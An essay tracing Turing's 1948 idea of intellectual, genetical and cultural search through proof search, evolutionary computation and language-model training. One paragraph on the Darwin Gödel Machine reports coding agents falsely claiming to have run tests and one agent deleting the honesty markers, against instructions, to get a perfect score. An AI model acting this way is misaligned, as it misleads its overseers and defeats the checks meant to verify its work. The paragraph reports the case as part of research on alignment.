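# Turing's three searches: intellectual, genetical and cultural routes to machine intelligence

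## Intelligence as search in Turing's 1948 report

Alan Turing's *Intelligent Machinery* (1948) is a report on whether machines can show intelligent behaviour. Turing (1912–1954) was a British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, before anyone had built one, and who broke German ciphers during the Second World War. Near the end of the report he suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of search, and he named three kinds:

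- Intellectual search is a search that a brain carries out for a combination with a particular property.
- Genetical search is natural selection, seen as a search for a combination of genes, with survival value as the criterion.
- Cultural search is the search for new techniques that the human community as a whole carries out and passes on by teaching.

Most of the argument concerns intellectual search. Turing gave the other two a short paragraph each.

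Turing wrote the report for the National Physical Laboratory in London, where he was chief architect of a planned computer, the Automatic Computing Engine. It was nominally an account of his sabbatical year at Cambridge. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, describe it as a wide-ranging and strikingly original survey of the prospects for machine intelligence. The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, dismissed it as a "schoolboy essay", according to Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015) in *Digital Genesis*. Turing left for the University of Manchester in 1948. The report was first printed in 1968, fourteen years after his death, in the collection *Cybernetics: Key Papers*, and again in 1969. Neither printing attracted much discussion.

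People instead read Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), published in the philosophy journal *Mind*. It describes the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, and proposes building a simple "child machine" and educating it. Turing's friend and fellow logician Robin Gandy remembered it as more propaganda than philosophy, an attempt to persuade people that computers were capable of intelligent behaviour. The paper's remarks on random search and on choosing the steps of a proof also fill gaps in the 1948 argument.

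### Universal machines, discipline and initiative

The argument starts from the universal machine, a computer that can do the work of any other computer when given a description of it, that is, a program. In 1950 Turing illustrated this with a toy example. A wheel has three positions and clicks round to the next one every second, unless someone holds it still with a lever. A lamp lights up in one of the positions. A small table describes the device by listing, for each position and lever setting, the position that comes next. A digital computer with this table in its store can look up what the wheel would do, second by second. Given another machine's table, the same computer can mimic that machine. Provided the computer has enough speed and storage, nobody has to build a new machine for each new job.

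A program is also a number. One of Turing's sample instructions is 6809430217, in which the final 17 stands for addition and the other digits give the two places in the store that hold the numbers to add. The instructions of a program, written one after another, form a single long whole number, and splitting that number into groups of ten digits recovers the program. Searching for a program is therefore the same as searching for a number, and the argument about search depends on this.

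A universal machine does exactly what its program prescribes. Turing called this quality discipline, and in 1948 he described converting a brain or machine into a universal machine as "the extremest form of discipline". He thought discipline was necessary because nobody could communicate properly with the machine without something like it. But he thought intelligence also required what he called initiative, and he tried to find out what initiative is by looking at the kind of problem that requires it.

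### "Find a number n such that..."

A very typical problem of this kind, Turing wrote, has the form "Find a number n such that...". A small example from the 1950 paper is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. (The answer is 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81.)

The form covers much more than puzzles about digits. Suppose someone wants a program that calculates a certain function, to a certain accuracy and within a certain time, on a particular computer. Programs correspond to whole numbers, so the task is to find a number n such that program n meets these requirements. Without the time limit, a tester could wait for ever on a program that never stops. Turing proposed to assume for the time being that all problems reduce to this form, and to reconsider when an obvious exception turned up. This is a large assumption, because it requires a test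 that recognises a solution, and many things that people do with their intellects, such as writing a good poem, have no agreed test.

The crudest method is to test the whole numbers in order until one passes. This works for the digit puzzle but fails for programs, because Turing expected the number sought to lie between 2^1000 and 2^1,000,000. The lower figure is about 10^301. A computer that tested 10^18 numbers a second for ten billion years would get through only about 3 × 10^35, enough to cover every program of up to about 118 binary digits, while the shortest programs in Turing's range have about 1,000.

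In 1950 Turing estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. A competent programmer could therefore write in a day a program that counting would not reach in ten billion years, so programmers do not find their programs by counting.

Max Newman, who had set up the computing laboratory at Manchester, raised the same difficulty about chess in a discussion with Turing in 1952. He said that a routine to analyse every possible variation of the game would take an hour or two to write and thousands of millions of years to run. Turing agreed that the time factor was the real technical difficulty. Jack Copeland quotes the exchange in an introduction to Turing's 1950 paper.

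His way round it in 1948 was to search for a proof. The steps are:

1. Build a logical system into the machine, such as that of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic.
2. The rules of the system do not settle what the machine does next, because at various stages they permit more than one step. Let the machine go through the possible series of choices in order.
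3. Stop when it proves a theorem whose form shows that it gives a solution to the original problem.

A little reasoning can rule out many candidates at once. In the digit puzzle, the number has to be a perfect square, and only seven of the 151 candidates from 50 to 200 are squares. The answer, 81, is the second of these.

But Turing saw that the method replaces one search with another. The machine now searches through series of choices instead of values of n, and there can be just as many series to try. If the rules permit ten steps at every stage, there are 10^36 different series of 36 steps, more than the imaginary computer above could try. Searching for proofs helps only if the proof is very short or the machine has some way to choose which steps to try first.

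The 1948 report has no rule for making that choice. Turing returned to it in 1950, writing that a reasoner has a very large number of permitted steps at each stage, and that the choice among them makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner". Every permitted step is sound, so the choice does not affect whether the reasoning is sound. He imagined a machine that held maxims about which steps to prefer, such as never using the slower of two methods. A teacher might supply some of these maxims, and the machine might arrive at others "by scientific induction", that is, by learning from experience which methods work.

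### Random against systematic search

The digit puzzle comes from a passage in which Turing compared two ways of searching without such guidance. The first is to count upwards from 51, and the second is to draw numbers at random until one works.

For this puzzle, counting is much better than drawing at random. Starting from 51, it reaches 81 on the 31st try. Each random draw from the 151 numbers has a 1 in 151 chance of hitting the answer, so a searcher who keeps no record and may repeat numbers needs 151 tries on average. After 151 draws, the searcher still has a 37% chance of having missed it.

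Turing nonetheless thought the random method was probably better for a learning machine, because the searcher does not have to remember which values it has tried, and a systematic search may first run into "an enormous block without any solutions". These reasons matter only when there are many solutions. With k answers in the range, random drawing needs 151/k tries on average. If there are ten answers, all between 191 and 200, counting from 51 takes 141 tries, while random drawing takes about 15. If the ten answers are scattered randomly, counting takes about 14 tries on average, nearly the same as random drawing.

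Random search therefore protects against starting in the wrong place, but it is not faster in general. This protection is sometimes not worth the extra tries. A searcher who can easily remember past draws can avoid repeating them, which reduces the average for the single-answer puzzle from 151 tries to 76.

Turing's preference for random search holds when solutions are plentiful, when nobody knows where they are, and when keeping a record takes more effort than occasionally repeating a trial. He thought that learning met the first condition, because a pupil is looking for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and very many forms of behaviour would do. He added that evolution also searches at random, because there is no way to keep track of the gene combinations already tried.

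None of this makes blind trial a practical way to find a program. With 2^1000 candidates, 3 × 10^35 random tests would be likely to find a working program only if about 3 × 10^265 of the candidates worked.

### Is intellectual activity mainly search?

Turing offered little evidence that intellectual activity consists mainly of search. He took the success of evolution as some confirmation, but evolution shows that a search can produce brains, not that brains work by searching.

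Turing ended the 1948 report with a chess experiment involving three people. A and C are rather poor chess players, and B operates a "paper machine" by following a written program by hand. C sits in a separate room, plays against either A or the paper machine, and tries to tell which. Turing expected C to find this quite difficult. He said this was an idealised form of an experiment he had actually done, but he didn't report the scores or the number of games.

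Turing and the economist David Champernowne had a program of this kind, Turochamp. It played its first game in 1948, according to the timeline in the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*. Turochamp illustrates search that is not exhaustive. It works out every move open to it and every reply, follows a few lines further, scores each resulting position, and picks the move that leads to the best score.

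Temtsin and Bartneck (2026) argue in *Turing's First Imitation Game* that restricting the game to poor human players makes the human more like the machine. They cite studies indicating that chess players choose moves both by searching and by recognising familiar positions, and that weaker players depend more on search while stronger players depend more on recognition. A poor player therefore does more of the searching that the paper machine does. On this reading, the game tests whether a machine can pass for a person and also whether a person who concentrates on a task with strict rules comes to resemble a machine.

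A simpler explanation for the poor players is that a strong player in A's place would have been distinguishable from the paper machine within a few moves, since Turing claimed only that the machine would play "a not very bad game of chess". Temtsin and Bartneck's reading is possible, but Turing does not say in the report that he chose weak players because of their searching.

The studies they cite matter more than the reading, because they bear directly on Turing's claim. If chess skill were mainly a matter of search, the best players should rely on search the most, but they rely on it less than beginners do. A defender of Turing can answer that masters learn to recognise positions through years of play and study, and that in 1950 Turing described learning itself as a search for behaviour that satisfies a teacher or some other criterion. The master's ability to recognise positions would then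 be the stored result of earlier searching.

If that answer counts everything anyone learns as the product of search, it is hard to say what evidence could count against the claim. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that people search when they do not already recognise what to do, and use what they do recognise to decide where to search. This fits both the chess studies and what happened to the search for proofs.

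### Proof search since Turing

Copeland and Proudfoot note that the American researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon popularized the idea that thinking is largely search. In 1956, Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw produced the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*. It worked backwards from the theorem and used rules of thumb, or heuristics, to choose which steps to try, rather than going through every possible series of steps. People wrote those rules by hand, much as Turing's teacher would have supplied maxims to the machine.

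Seventy years later the rules of thumb are mostly learned. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's language model. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

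The checking half of this is very close to what Turing described in 1948. He wanted the machine to stop at a theorem whose form showed that it solved the problem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), issued the day after the release, certifies such a theorem. Dozens of people compiled the files without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem exactly matched the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several separately written checking programs then accepted the proof, and two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

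*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes further checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

The searching half differs from the 1948 method. Nobody could have tried the possible choices in order, because even if each line of the short version had offered only two alternatives, there would have been more than 10^22,000 combinations. Alpöge started from an analogy with a known argument that settles a related question, and steered the work towards a setting where the same trick might apply. Claude then supplied much of the technical argument, and moved well ahead of Alpöge towards the end. A language model learns from a very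 large body of human writing which continuations are likely to be worth trying, and this learned guidance took the place of enumeration in Turing's second step.

Much of the guidance came from earlier mathematicians. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, but in the process it raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) credits the decades of mathematicians' research that Claude drew on for that result.

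## Genetical search: the child machine and evolutionary computation

The 1948 report has only two sentences on genetical search, Turing's name for natural selection seen as a search. Two years later, in the last part of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he estimated how long it would take to program a mind by hand and then suggested running such a search on a computer, an idea absent from the 1948 report.

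### The child machine

Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than about 10^9 binary digits of storage to play the imitation game satisfactorily. Sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day, might produce that much in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. Turing remarked that "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

Turing observed that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. A programmer might therefore write only a child's mind and teach it the rest. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", because a small mechanism would be easy to program. But he also considered a child machine with a complete system of logic built in. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating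 a human child.

Nobody could expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter has to teach one, see how well it learns, then try another and see whether it does better or worse. Turing matched the parts of this process to the parts of evolution:

- The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material.
- Changes to the child machine correspond to mutations.
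- The judgment of the experimenter corresponds to natural selection.

In present-day terms, this is a pair of nested loops. A teacher educates one machine in the inner loop, and the experimenter compares the results and changes the design in the outer loop. Much machine-learning research still follows this pattern. Researchers alter a model's design, train the model, and keep the change if the trained model does better.

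The distinction also helps with a paradox that Turing raised. A machine's rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, so it is unclear how learning could change them. He answered that learning changes only rules of a "less pretentious kind", which hold for a time, and he invited a comparison with the Constitution of the United States. Education is then like passing new laws under a fixed constitution, which the experimenter rewrites between one machine and the next.

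Each trial in the outer loop is slow because it includes a whole education. If every machine needed twenty years of schooling, testing 59 designs one after another would take 1,180 years. The scheme is practical only if teaching is quick, the experimenter can judge a machine early, or a few trials are enough.

### Why an experimenter might beat evolution

Turing hoped that his process would be faster than evolution for two reasons. He wrote that "the survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages", and thought an intelligent experimenter should be able to measure them sooner. The experimenter also need not rely on random mutations, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will correct it.

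To see roughly how much the second reason matters, suppose the task is to match a hidden string of 20 binary digits, starting from a string with 10 digits wrong. Guessing whole strings at random takes 2^20, or 1,048,576, tries on average.

Now suppose the searcher flips one digit at random, learns how many digits are right, and keeps the change only if that number rises. With k digits wrong, the chance of picking one of them is k/20, so the next improvement takes 20/k tries on average. Starting with 10 wrong digits, the whole search takes about 59 tries on average, which is 20 × (1/10 + 1/9 + ... + 1/2 + 1). An experimenter who can see which digits are wrong needs only 10 flips.

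| Method | 20 digits, 10 wrong | 1,000 digits, 500 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the whole string at random | 1,048,576 tries | about 10^301 tries |
| Flip a random digit, keep improvements | about 59 tries | about 6,800 tries |
| Flip a digit known to be wrong | 10 tries | 500 tries |

Most of the gain comes from selection. Knowing where the errors are cuts the number of tries by a further factor of about six for the short string and fourteen for the long one. This knowledge helps most near the end, when few errors remain and a random flip usually lands on a digit that is already right. The last three errors account for about 37 of the 59 tries. Even an experimenter whose diagnosis is right only half the time needs about 20 tries, provided the failures are undone.

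All of this depends on a score for partial success. If the searcher learns only whether the whole string is right, every wrong string scores the same, and a searcher who keeps only improvements never leaves the starting point. One who also keeps changes that make no difference wanders at random and needs more than a million flips on average, so selection does no better than blind guessing.

Real programs are much harder to find by this kind of search than the string. Turing noted that most of the programs people could put into a machine would make it do something senseless, and a program with one wrong digit may fail as badly as one with hundreds. The search therefore needs a fitness function, a rule for scoring candidates, that gives some credit to programs on the way to a good one. Teaching the machines could provide such a score, since an experimenter can prefer a machine that learns half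 its lessons to one that learns none.

### Did Turing invent genetic algorithms?

An evolutionary algorithm makes varied copies of candidate solutions, scores them, keeps the better ones and repeats. In the formal description by Burgin and Eberbach (2013), in *Evolutionary Turing in the Context of Evolutionary Machines*, the algorithm starts with a population X[0]. At each step t it applies a variation operator and a selection operator to X[t] to produce X[t+1], and it aims for a population that satisfies the search condition. Turing's 1950 scheme fits this description if the population can be a single machine and the fitness function can be a person's judgment.

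Burgin and Eberbach go further, claiming that Turing's 1948 report proposed what people now call genetic algorithms for training his "unorganised machines", networks of simple logical units that start out with random connections. A genetic algorithm usually keeps many candidates at once and combines parts of two parents to make a new one. The report describes neither feature. It describes a teacher organising a single network by interfering with it from outside, which belongs to the inner loop. Burgin and Eberbach are also careless with other history, saying that Turing worked on the Colossus computer to break Enigma, when engineers built Colossus to attack a different German cipher.

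John Koza, who developed genetic programming, a method that evolves whole programs, read the three searches in Turing's 1948 report as three ways to build an intelligent machine, through logic, through knowledge acquired from other people, and through evolution. He acknowledged that Turing had not said how to carry out the evolutionary search. The field has still adopted the report, which has an entry in the genetic programming bibliography that Langdon compiles. But Koza's reading suits the 1950 paper better, because in 1948 Turing mentioned genetical search as something that happens in nature, to support a claim about the intellect.

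Burgin and Eberbach concede that the 1948 work had no impact on evolutionary computation, because Turing died and the report stayed unpublished for twenty years. This does not account for the 1950 paper, which was in print and widely read but did not become the field's common starting point. Taylor and colleagues cite a count by the computer scientist David Fogel that suggests people may have arrived at the idea independently as many as ten times in the 1940s and 1950s. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann was working out how a machine could copy itself, pass on its mutations and so evolve into something more complicated.

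Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first substantial experiments between 1953 and 1956, in von Neumann's group at Princeton. He used a row of cells whose states changed according to the states of certain neighbours. Groups of states began to reproduce, exchange material and live as parasites on one another. In later work, when two groups competed to reproduce into the same space, the program decoded each into a strategy for a simple game, and the winner reproduced.

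Taylor and colleagues say that Turing, too, began practical experiments with evolution. They quote his statement that he taught a child machine "a few things" by an unorthodox method. The statement comes from the 1950 paper's discussion of reward and punishment and concerns teaching one machine. It is evidence that he tried the inner loop, teaching, but not that he ever altered a child machine and compared the two versions. Turing therefore has a good claim to have published an early proposal for finding a learning program by mutation and selection, but a weak claim to genetic algorithms.

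From the mid-1950s to the mid-1980s, most researchers used evolution as a practical tool for optimisation. Those who hoped for open-ended digital life were repeatedly disappointed in the same way. As Taylor and colleagues describe, many systems produce a burst of interesting activity and then stop producing anything qualitatively new.

### Language models as the source of mutations

For most of this history the mutations were random, as they are in nature. Turing also described a second kind of mutation, a change that someone proposes after studying the candidate. This kind needed a person until language models could write code.

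AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced at Google DeepMind, uses language models in this way. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, sets out the steps:

1. A person writes instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores other programs.
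2. The system draws earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes a changed version of the code.
4. The system compiles the new program and the evaluator scores it.
5. Only correct programs with high scores go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

The database also preserves variety, for example by evolving separate populations on "islands", so that one early success does not displace everything else. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model as the source of variation and the evaluator as the fitness function.

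AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, as VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reported. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve also made Google's data centres and chip designs more efficient. Google DeepMind (2025) said that AlphaEvolve had even cut the training time of the language models that propose its mutations, though only by about 1%.

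The method does not depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve*, an open-source system that first appeared in October 2025 and was revised by its developers in March 2026, combines language models with evolution in separate populations, called islands. *CodeEvolve* (2025) gives results that equal or beat AlphaEvolve's published ones on 5 of 9 benchmarks. With matched settings and budgets, it also did better than two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems. Google has turned AlphaEvolve into a product, which became generally available in July 2026, according to its product manager, Nawalgaria.

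These systems realise only one of Turing's two advantages, intelligent mutation. Judgment is still mechanical, because the evaluator applies a fixed rule thousands of times. People have to put their own judgment into that rule beforehand, which is hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of specialists using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that would steer it towards valid solutions. Often they could not say what they wanted until they had seen early results.

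AlphaEvolve also usually evolves a solution to a problem, and nobody then educates the solution. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes closer to searching for a better machine, because it evolves coding agents. Each agent is a language model plus the surrounding program that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code. The system picks an agent from an archive, has it rewrite part of its own surrounding program, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Working agents stay in the archive even when they are not the best, because a mediocre agent may have better descendants. Over 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages.

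The same project produced a clear case of an agent gaming its score. Some agents reported running tests that they had not run, so the researchers added a score for honest reporting, based on markers that the agent's program wrote whenever it really used a tool. One descendant achieved a perfect score by removing the markers, against explicit instructions, so the detector found nothing. An experimenter who read the code could see the trick at once, but the scoring rule could not catch it. Whether selection can be relied on to produce the goals its designers intend is part of the wider debate about AI alignment.

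The philosopher Nick Bostrom had discussed machines of this sort in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he quoted the child-machine passage and contrasted Turing's idea with a "seed AI". On Bostrom's reading, a child machine has a fairly fixed design and develops by accumulating content, whereas a seed AI improves its own design. This reading leaves out Turing's outer loop, in which the design does change, although in the 1950 paper the experimenter makes the changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine is partly a seed AI, since its agents rewrite their own programs but not the language model inside them.

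### What it would cost to rerun evolution

Bostrom also used evolution as evidence that human-level AI is possible, as others had before him. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared human-level AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers reasoned that if a mindless process could produce human intelligence, people could probably produce it too.

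Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of this argument. In the first, the success of evolution suggests that the problem is not extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. In the second, engineers could run evolution again on a fast enough computer, and one can estimate how much computation this would take.

They counted neurons because they assumed that most of the computation in the search would go into running each animal's brain to see how well it does. The world has about 10^19 insects. Giving each one the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly makes 10^24, and multiplying by ten to cover all other animals makes 10^25. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so to finish in one year, a computer would have to run those neurons a billion times faster than they run in nature. A very simple model of a neuron takes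 about 1,000 operations per second, a realistic electrical model takes about 1.2 million, and the most detailed models take up to 10,000 times more than the electrical one. More abstract models might take a thousandth as many operations as the simple one.

Shulman and Bostrom give the result as 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one appears to be a mistake, because 10^25 neurons at one operation per second each, sped up 10^9 times, would require 10^34. The fastest computer of the time performed 10^16 operations per second.

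They thought that an engineer could achieve the same result with much less computation. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of it went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. It also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Avoiding such waste might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they saw no good way to tell which. However, the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which would raise it.

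The estimate also assumes that evolution on a planet like Earth would reliably lead to intelligence. That it did so here is weak evidence, because of what Shulman and Bostrom call an observation selection effect. Even if only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produced a species as intelligent as humans, every member of such a species would find that its own planet had produced one. If intelligence is that rare, an engineer might have to simulate enormous numbers of planets to get one success.

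How far this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability, which they illustrate with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1000. If someone wakes up in one of the first ten rooms, how likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers in some suitable class. Heads is then 100 times as likely as tails, because after heads everyone is in a low-numbered room, and after tails only 1% are. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. In this example the two effects cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

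The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since the universe would then have far more observers. Shulman and Bostrom note that some will object to drawing so strong a conclusion from almost no evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, human existence is equally expected whether intelligence evolves easily or not, so the evidence has to come from things that observers were not bound to find. For example, octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from humans, and the last common ancestor of the two was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants are also impressively intelligent.

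This makes it unlikely that complex learning evolved only through extraordinary luck. But the evidence does not cover traits the common ancestor already had, such as neurons, or the step from a crow's abilities to a human's, which is known to have happened only once. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence should raise confidence in human-level AI, but that intelligence may still be exceedingly hard to evolve.

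Engineers have since made much progress without rerunning evolution. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that the company had used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. A reply to the post points out that the largest models could have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of the models.

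A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the published range for evolution comes to 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations in total. That is 3 × 10^12 to 3 × 10^25 times as many as one of these Claude models took. With the corrected lower figure, the smallest ratio is 3 × 10^15.

The gap shows that the computation needed to repeat evolution doesn't tell us the minimum needed to build a very capable system. This supports the version of the argument in which engineers find some other method. It does not show that engineers search trillions of times more efficiently than evolution, because the two totals cover different work. The figure for Claude covers only the inner loop, training one model whose design researchers had already chosen, while the figure for evolution also covers the outer loop, including every failed design over a billion years. A fair comparison would add the experiments and abandoned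 models behind Claude, and perhaps the evolution of the researchers. It would also have to account for the human writing Claude learned from, which no animal in the simulation would start with.

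## Cultural search: education, language and what a community passes on

The human writing that Claude learned from is a product of what Turing called cultural search. He wrote in 1948 that an isolated person develops no intellectual power. People have to live among others and absorb their techniques for the first twenty years of life. They may then do a little research of their own and make a very few discoveries, which they pass on. Turing therefore credited the search for new techniques to the community rather than to individuals.

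Learning from other people qualifies Turing's claim that intellectual activity consists mainly of search. Someone who knows a thousand techniques and discovered one of them did very little of the searching behind that knowledge, and mostly learned what others had found.

Turing offered no evidence for his claim that isolated people develop no intellectual power, and the claim is too strong as a general rule about animals. Octopuses grow up without their parents, yet they learn and use tools. The claim is more plausible for techniques such as long division, which hardly anyone would invent alone.

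### The wolf with a human cortex

Elsewhere in the report, Turing explained how cultural and genetical search depend on each other. He thought that much of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, has no fixed function at birth and that training organises it. English and French speakers, for example, differ because the language areas of their brains had different training. Such a cortex should need few genes, since the genes would not have to specify the finished circuits. This might suggest that intelligent species evolve easily.

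Turing thought a cortex was nearly useless until something organised it. If a mutation gave a wolf a human cortex, he saw little reason to expect the wolf to have any selective advantage. But if the mutation happened to spread through a small community of "parrot-like wolves" that already had speech, the wolves could pass information from one generation to the next, and natural selection might then favour the new cortex. Turing called all this rather speculative.

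The example is circular because natural selection favours a brain that learns from others only where there is something to learn, but a culture needs brains that can learn. Turing's solution was a simple kind of speech that does not require a human cortex.

He probably underestimated what a better cortex could do for a lone wolf, which can also learn from its own experience. But if he was right that large brains pay off mainly in company, this may help to explain why the step from a crow's abilities to a human's is known to have happened only once. Anyone who reran evolution on a computer would then have to simulate communities as well as brains. Turing's child machine avoids this difficulty because its teachers already have a culture. (Writers on AI alignment disagree about whether culture also explains how suddenly human abilities grew.)

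### Teaching a machine by pleasure and pain

The 1948 report also describes a machine that a teacher can train, which Turing called the P-type. Its behaviour comes from a table that gives, for each situation, what the machine does and which situation comes next. Most of the table is blank at the start. Training works as follows:

1. When the machine reaches a blank entry, it fills the entry at random, marks it as tentative and acts on it.
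2. The machine goes on using its tentative entries until the teacher sends a signal.
3. A pain signal cancels every tentative entry, so that those entries are blank again.
4. A pleasure signal makes every tentative entry permanent.

The names do not imply that the machine feels anything. Proudfoot (2014) points out in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"* that one could just as well call a pain signal a cancellation instruction.

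The speed of training depends on how often the teacher responds. Suppose ten entries are blank, and each has one right and one wrong option. A teacher who responds after every choice needs two signals per entry on average, or about 20 in all. A teacher who waits until all ten are full, and rewards the machine only if every one is right, needs 2^10, or 1,024, signals on average, because each pain signal cancels the right entries along with the wrong ones. Researchers call this difficulty the credit assignment problem and still struggle with it.

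Turing gave a P-type machine an external memory and, working on paper, trained it into a universal machine. He found the method "a little disappointing" because it was too unlike the way people teach a child. He first ran the machine under continuous pain for thousands of steps and watched its behaviour until he had worked out its internal structure. Then he decided what the finished table should contain and used pain and pleasure to train those entries into it. Turing had done all the intellectual work beforehand, and the machine only made random guesses.

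Turing wanted to try such machines on an electronic computer. Rouly's *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines* describes versions that ran on one about half a century later. One controlled a simulated mouse that had to find food by smell. All 255 mice in a comparison group without the learning mechanism died. Most of the 255 mice that had it also failed to learn how to survive, and they lasted about 2,900 movements on average. Three learned so well that they were still alive after about 20,000 movements, when Rouly had to stop them. Their tables showed that they had learned to stay near the food and not to explore.

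Rouly sometimes gave a new mouse the table an earlier mouse had built up. Mice with successful predecessors seemed to survive better, though these were only informal trials. This is a very simple case of one machine passing what it has learned to another.

### How much a reward can teach

In 1950 Turing explained why reward and punishment can be only part of teaching. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil is roughly limited to the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child who has to discover the text of "Casabianca", a Felicia Hemans poem that British schoolchildren used to recite, through a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" takes the form of a blow.

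A yes-or-no signal has two possible values, so n signals can distinguish at most 2^n texts. The first four lines of "Casabianca" have 126 letters and spaces. Each can be any of 27 symbols, so there are 27^126, or about 2^599, possible texts of that length. A pupil who knows no English therefore needs about 600 signals, and if each "no" is a blow, about half of them would be blows.

A pupil who already knows English needs far fewer signals, because much of the text is predictable. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that a letter of English in a long passage carries roughly one bit, the information in one yes-or-no answer. That would reduce the 600 signals to about 130. A teacher who can read the four lines aloud can teach them without any blows.

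This is why Turing wanted what he called "unemotional" channels, meaning any input other than pleasure and pain. He planned to use rewards and punishments to teach the machine to obey orders in some language, and then to send the orders through the other channels. In one of his examples, the machine already accepts everything its teacher says as true. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine adds the order to its established facts and starts work. Rewards and punishments only have to teach the machine to obey, because the teacher can convey everything else in language.

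Turing argued that education is possible wherever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions, even without speech or sight. His example was Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing as a small child.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Developers of language models have reversed Turing's order. They first pretrain a model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

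Pretraining supplies far more information than reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and is corrected at every token. In reinforcement learning, it often gets a single mark for a whole answer. Suppose a passage and an answer are each 1,000 tokens long. If each token of the passage carries two bits that the model could not predict, the passage supplies 2,000 bits, while marking the answer right or wrong supplies at most one bit.

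John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab made the same comparison in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). They estimated that reinforcement learning supplies about a thousand times less information per token than training on text when answers are thousands of tokens long. They also found that training a very small number of added parameters worked as well for reinforcement learning as training the whole model, which makes sense if there is little information to store.

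A mark carries the most information, one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a mark carries only about 0.011 bits on average, because almost every mark is an expected failure. A model that hardly ever succeeds therefore learns very little from reinforcement learning. Pretraining raises the success rate enough to make rewards informative, much as knowing English helps the pupil guess the poem.

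Some bits are more useful than others, however. Many of the 2,000 bits in the passage reflect incidental choices of wording. The mark depends on whether the answer works, so it can favour a method that nobody has ever written down.

In 1950, Turing doubted that human works and customs were good material for learning by induction. A learner who sees too small a sample may go wrong, as English children do when they decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. Pretraining deals with this partly by using an enormous sample, but it still contains far more of some languages than others.

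### Do language models take part in the search?

Pretraining resembles the twenty years that Turing's person spends absorbing other people's techniques. Researchers disagree about whether the resemblance goes any further.

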